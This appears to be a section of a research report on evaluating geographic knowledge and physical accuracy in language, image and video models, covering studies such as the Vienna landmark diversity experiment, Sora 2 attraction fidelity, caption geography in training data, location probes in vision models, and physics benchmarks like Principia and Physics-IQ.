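Two small experiments suggest that size alone doesn't remove the problem. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. They then gave it pairs of differently worded sets of clues that allowed the same arrangements, and asked whether further statements could be true. Its compression score was only 0.21, meaning that for most pairs it accepted a statement after one set of clues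 and rejected it after the other.

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, and asked for the force at the others. Most of the predictions were poor. However, the models weren't told that the numbers were forces. They surely could have stated Newton's law if asked, so, as with the rank-size rule, they failed to apply something they could explain. All three models are also well behind current ones, so the results don't show how a 2026 model would do.

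A researcher could easily adapt the compression and distinction tests to what such a model has learned about real places. "The capital of Chad" and "the city across the river from Kousséri, in Cameroon" both refer to N'Djamena, so a model should give the same answers about distances, neighbours and climate whichever description the prompt uses. For the distinction test, the researcher could ask the same questions about the capitals of Niger and Nigeria, which are some 800 km apart although the countries have similar names. The researcher should first check that the model can name the city from each description. Otherwise, a contradiction might only mean that the model has never learned where Kousséri is.

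## Measuring the world shown by image and video models

A program can check whether two written answers about N'Djamena agree, but checking a picture of N'Djamena is harder. Many image models refine random noise step by step into a picture, so they never assign a probability to the word "Chad". Even a model that builds an image piece by piece has no piece that stands for a country. A person or another model therefore has to judge which place the picture shows and whether it shows that place correctly.

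### Judging where a picture is

Researchers often use a vision-language model, which takes images as input and answers in text, as the judge. These models recognise some parts of the world better than others. *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 48.8% on photographs from developed regions and 41.7% on photographs from less developed ones. *Where on Earth?* (2025) used 810 images from around the world and found scores up to 42.7% higher in some areas than in others. According to *GeoBiaset* (2026), earlier research found large drops in accuracy on African images, with guesses shifted towards richer countries.

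Such a judge can make a balanced image model look skewed. Suppose a model draws 50 scenes in France and 50 in Chad, and the judge places every French scene correctly but mistakes 15 of the Chadian ones for France. The reported shares would be 65% for France and 35% for Chad. A researcher can correct for this by first testing the judge on real photographs. If the judge recognises 70% of Chadian photographs and never mistakes France for Chad, the true share of Chadian scenes is 35% / 0.7, or 50%. The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates with generated pictures as with photographs, which may not be true.

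### Thirty pictures of Vienna

In *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, Liu and colleagues sent the prompt "Generate an image of Vienna." to five OpenAI image models, 30 times each in separate sessions. They also sent it to GPT-4o, a chat model that rewrites the request before passing it to an image model. They recorded the landmark in the foreground of each picture, then calculated the effective number of landmarks with the formulas used earlier for text defaults.

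GPT Image 1 put St. Stephen's Cathedral in the foreground of 29 of its 30 pictures (97%) and the Karlskirche, another church, in the foreground of the other. Its effective number of landmarks is 1.16, the lowest of any model.

DALL·E 2, the oldest model, produced a recognisable landmark in only 67% of its pictures, compared with 90% for DALL·E 3 and 100% for the newer models. Yet it spread its pictures most evenly among landmarks. Liu and colleagues conclude that newer models aren't necessarily more diverse. But GPT Image 1.5, the newest model, was the most diverse under some settings once they discounted similar landmarks, so the results don't show a steady decline. DALL·E 2's lead is also based on only about 20 usable pictures.

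The discount for similarity is itself crude. It depends on the number of steps d between two landmarks in Wikidata's system of categories:

similarity = 1 / (1 + d).

St. Stephen's is three steps from the Karlskirche and four from the Vienna State Opera, so the similarities are 0.25 and 0.20. Adding a second church therefore increases diversity almost as much as adding an opera house.

The rewritten prompts from GPT-4o and DALL·E 3 were more diverse than the pictures, judging by the first landmark each prompt mentioned. This suggests the model loses some variety when it draws the picture. But the comparison is rough, because a prompt can mention the opera house first and still reasonably lead to a picture with the cathedral in front.

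One picture shows the cathedral in the foreground and the opera house behind it, a view that doesn't exist in Vienna. It still counts as valid because the landmarks are recognisable. Counting landmarks also ignores differences in season, viewpoint and surroundings. *GeoDiv* (2026), a framework for measuring geographic diversity in images, scores the appearance of the main object and the background separately.

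The experiment covers one city and one prompt. With only 30 pictures per model, a landmark's absence doesn't show that the model never draws it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to associate a city with its central landmarks. Without pictures of Vienna that people drew or chose, we can't tell whether the models show a narrower range of landmarks than people would.

### Five hundred tourist attractions

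Diversity is a poor measure of a picture's accuracy. To measure accuracy, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?*, compared videos from OpenAI's Sora 2 with photographs of real attractions. They chose 500 attractions from a public collection of landmark photographs, covering different regions and levels of popularity (measured by Wikipedia page views). Annotators picked one representative photograph of each attraction, GPT-5.1 described the scene in it, and Sora 2 made a four-second video from the description.

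Liu and Zhang compared five frames of each video with the photograph using two automatic scores, one that matches patches of the images and one that matches fine details such as parts of a façade. GPT-5.1 and human annotators also rated the resemblance from 0 to 5. Both automatic scores and GPT-5.1's ratings correlated with the human ratings. A separate score for general video quality had little or no correlation with them, so a video could look good without closely resembling the photograph.

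| Region | Attractions | Average human score |
|---|---|---|
| Americas | 67 | 3.62 |
| Oceania | 5 | 3.60 |
| Europe | 249 | 3.02 |
| Africa | 8 | 3.00 |
| Asia | 52 | 2.93 |
| Global North | 271 | 3.16 |
| Global South | 178 | 3.00 |

Liu and Zhang expected a strong bias towards rich and Western countries, like the one in language models, but concluded that Sora 2's visual knowledge is relatively uniform. The gap between the Global North and the Global South was small, at 0.17 points. Popularity, measured by page views, also correlated only weakly with human scores (0.23).

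The claim about continents is weaker. Liu and Zhang treated two regions as equivalent if the difference was reliably below one point. The Americas score 0.69 points higher than Asia, with a 95% interval of 0.38 to 0.99, so they narrowly count as equivalent. But 0.69 points is about 0.8 times the typical spread of scores within a region, which most researchers would call a large difference. Africa's eight attractions are too few for any conclusion, since the average could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.4 to 3.6.

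The prompts may also have concealed gaps in Sora 2's knowledge. Each one described the building, its surroundings and the viewpoint, so the model could produce a reasonable likeness of an attraction absent from its training data. When Liu and Zhang tried one-sentence prompts for 50 attractions, the average score from GPT-5.1 fell only from 3.78 to 3.49, but GPT-5.1 had written these prompts from the photographs too. A better test would give only the attraction's name and country. The sample also leaves out rarely photographed places, where a model's knowledge is most likely to be poor.

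Liu and Zhang suggest that the regional gaps may be small because Sora 2 is mediocre everywhere, with most scores between 3 and 4. If so, the gaps could widen as video models improve.

### Accurate pictures without variety

A model can be accurate but not diverse, or the reverse. Suppose houses in Chad come in ten equally common types. Model A always draws the same type, and draws it correctly. Model B draws eight of the types, but 40% of its pictures don't look like any house in Chad.

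| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of generated pictures that resemble real ones | 100% | 60% |
| Recall: share of real pictures that resemble a generated one | 10% | 80% |

Model A is better for someone who needs one picture for a textbook, while Model B is better for someone who wants to show the range of houses and can discard the bad pictures. If we measured only diversity, B would rank higher, partly because its wrong pictures add variety too.

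*Where Do Images Come From?* applied these two measures to Stable Diffusion v1.3, an early open image model. For each of 20 subjects and many countries, the researchers generated 250 pictures from prompts such as "photo of a car in India" and compared them with real photographs from the model's training data. Precision was moderate to high, but recall was near zero. The generated Indian cars tended to look old and dilapidated, while the real photographs showed many kinds.

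Some of this gap comes from the prompts, which named only the subject and the country. Captions of real photographs can contain more detail, although the researchers used only captions of up to ten tokens. Newer models may do better, but GPT Image 1's pictures of Vienna also show recognisable content with little variety.

### Where the training pictures come from

The same study looked for the source of such skews in three collections of images with English captions: Re-LAION, DataComp and Conceptual Captions. For each subject, the researchers took up to a million captions that mentioned it. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracted any place names and looked them up in GeoNames. It then used the matches and the rest of the caption to choose a country, for example whether "Cambridge" was in Britain or the United States. Another program removed images that didn't show the subject. On 5,000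 captions the researchers had labelled by hand, Gemini's precision was 91% and its recall 93%.

More than half the captions had no identifiable location. Among the rest, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48%, compared with 3.8% for all of Africa and 1.8% for South America. A country's share of these captions correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.82). In Re-LAION, the correlation between a country's share and its population was only 0.26.

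Language explains part of the skew, since South America's share rose to 26.4% in Spanish captions. A larger share doesn't guarantee more varied images. Norway appears more often than Mexico in Re-LAION, but its images are less diverse, with many showing mountains, scenic views and bridges.

These shares predict the general direction of a model's output. *Where Do Images Come From?* cites a 2023 study in which image models given prompts without a country, such as "photo of a house", drew too many scenes from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and India. Stable Diffusion v1.3 learned only from the English LAION images, so the agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the researchers didn't compare each country's share of captions with its share of generated images, so they can't say how much of the skew the captions explain.

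Captions without a location make such a prediction harder. In Re-LAION, 83% of captions for kitchens name no place, compared with 20% for flags. A prompt for "a kitchen" most resembles the captions that name no place, and the method can't determine where those pictures come from. People may also leave out the country when they think it is obvious, so captions with a location might understate the United States' share.

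### Location inside vision models

Captions may also teach a model to recognise where a photograph was taken. Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*. They gave each model photographs instead of place names and applied the linear probes described earlier at every layer. The photographs came from a landmark collection and from Flickr, which they sorted into 40 groups such as streets, food and signs.

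For models trained on both images and text, the probe's R² reached about 0.8 on landmarks and streets. The larger of these models averaged above 0.4 over all groups, while models trained only on images mostly averaged below 0.3. The probe recovered little information about location from close-ups of objects and food in any model. It recovered some from photographs of signs and text, but only in the models trained with text.

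Models differ in their training images as well as in their use of text, so the most informative comparison is between models trained on the same images. MetaCLIP learned to match the images with captions, while the Web-SSL models learned from the images alone, either by producing consistent representations of altered versions of an image (DINO) or by filling in hidden parts (MAE).

| Model | Uses captions | Parameters | R² on landmarks |
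|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP | Yes | 87 million | 0.53 |
| MetaCLIP | Yes | 300 million | 0.70 |
| MetaCLIP | Yes | 600 million | 0.73 |
| Web-SSL DINO | No | 300 million | 0.26 |
| Web-SSL DINO | No | 1 billion | 0.39 |
| Web-SSL DINO | No | 7 billion | 0.56 |
| Web-SSL MAE | No | 1 billion | 0.14 |

MetaCLIP, a model with 300 million parameters trained on images with captions, did better than a model with 7 billion parameters trained without captions. MetaCLIP also trained for more steps, so captions may not account for the whole difference. The DINO models improved with size, which shows that images alone can still teach a model something about location.

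Captions probably help so much because many of them name the place. If nearly half of MetaCLIP's training captions do, as in the collections described above, the model trained on millions of rough location labels. Its geographic knowledge would then be less of a by-product of training than it seems, since matching a picture to "a street in Lisbon" partly requires recognising Lisbon.

In models trained only on images, location became easier to read in later layers. In vision-language models, the accuracy of the readout stopped improving partway through the layers, and in Gemma 3 it declined. When Locatelli and colleagues added a prompt asking for the coordinates, the decline was much smaller, and R² for Qwen2.5-VL rose as high as 0.88 on landmarks. Asking for coordinates had made almost no difference when Gurnee and Tegmark probed place names in Llama-2. A place name already identifies the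 location, whereas a vision-language model may work it out from a photograph only when the task requires it.

The errors differed greatly by continent. Gemma 3's median error was 753 km in Europe, 1,866 km in Africa and 3,965 km in South America. But about two thirds of the landmark photographs were from Europe and only about 1% from Africa, so the probe was trained on far more European examples. The errors therefore reflect both what the model represents and how much training data the probe had for each continent.

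Locatelli and colleagues also tested whether a model uses this information. In Qwen2.5-VL's activations, they replaced the numbers that mattered most to the probe with those from a photograph of another place. In one case, the model then described Egypt's Step Pyramid as being in Rome. Across 208 pairs of photographs, however, at most 11% of the edits changed the location while keeping the landmark's name, and reaching 11% required replacing 60% of the numbers. Such a large edit changes much more than location, so this is only weak evidence that the model relies on what the probe reads.

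### Blocks, balls and pendulums

Correctness in a video includes whether objects move as they do in the real world, as well as whether it shows the right cathedral. Motion is hard to check because a generated video has no known scale or frame rate, so a researcher can't tell how fast a ball is falling in metres per second.

Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoided the problem by comparing two objects in the same video. For example, two blocks of different mass that slide down identical slopes should reach the bottom together, whatever the scale. If a and b are two quantities that should be equal, such as the arrival times, the score is

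S = 1 − |a − b| / (|a| + |b|).

If one block takes 2 seconds and the other takes 3, the score is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8.

They filmed real experiments, gave six video models the first frame and a text prompt, and tracked the objects in the generated videos. The table shows three of the eight kinds of experiment and the average over all eight.

| Model | Falling balls | Sliding blocks | Collisions | Average of all eight |
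|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2-14B | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Wan2.2-5B | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Cosmos-2.5-14B | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Cosmos-2.5-2B | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The collision scores look suspiciously low. They give the share of scenes in which the correct block travelled further, so a model that chose at random would score about 0.5. Scores near zero probably include videos in which the blocks didn't move or the program couldn't track them. Without collisions and projectiles, which are scored in the same way, the two best models would average just over 0.5, still far from a perfect score of 1.

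Thozhiyoor and colleagues also say that larger models aren't more physically consistent. Their figures support a milder claim, because the larger model had the higher average in both families, although it did worse on some experiments.

All six models scored around 0.8 on VBench, a standard test of visual quality. Realistic appearance therefore didn't guarantee physical accuracy. But the six VBench scores are too similar to show whether visual quality and physical accuracy are related in general, so the paper's claim that they are "nearly orthogonal" is too strong.

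Physics-IQ, an earlier benchmark, offers more direct evidence. Its researchers filmed 66 experiments twice from three angles. A model receives the start of a recording and generates the next five seconds, and a program compares this video with the real recording on where, when and how much movement occurs. The differences between the two takes show how much an experiment varies naturally, which sets the best score to expect from a model. The researchers found that visual realism and physical understanding were largely uncorrelated.

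Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) later audited that benchmark in *Physics-IQ Verified*. They judged 69 of the 198 prompts unclear and found movement unrelated to the experiment in 59 recordings. One prompt described a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck but didn't indicate its speed, so a video in which the ball stopped early would lose points without breaking any law of physics. After the corrections, 4 of the 15 pairs among six models reversed order in the ranking. Measurement errors usually weaken correlations, so the original scores may have understated any link between realism and physical accuracy.

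Other tests also find frequent physical errors. In Du, Zou and colleagues (2026), *Physion-Eval*, experts found at least one error in 83.3% of generated third-person videos and 93.5% of first-person ones. The scenes were chosen because physics matters in them, so the rates for ordinary videos may be lower. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) tested eight models on 40 tasks and also reports a gap between how smoothly a video runs and how well it follows physical laws.

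Automatic judges are of limited help here too. Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested four vision-language models on videos that either followed or broke a physical law. The best model judged about two thirds of the videos correctly, and the other three did little better than guessing. Until such judges improve, tracking the objects and measuring their motion is safer than asking a model whether a video looks right.
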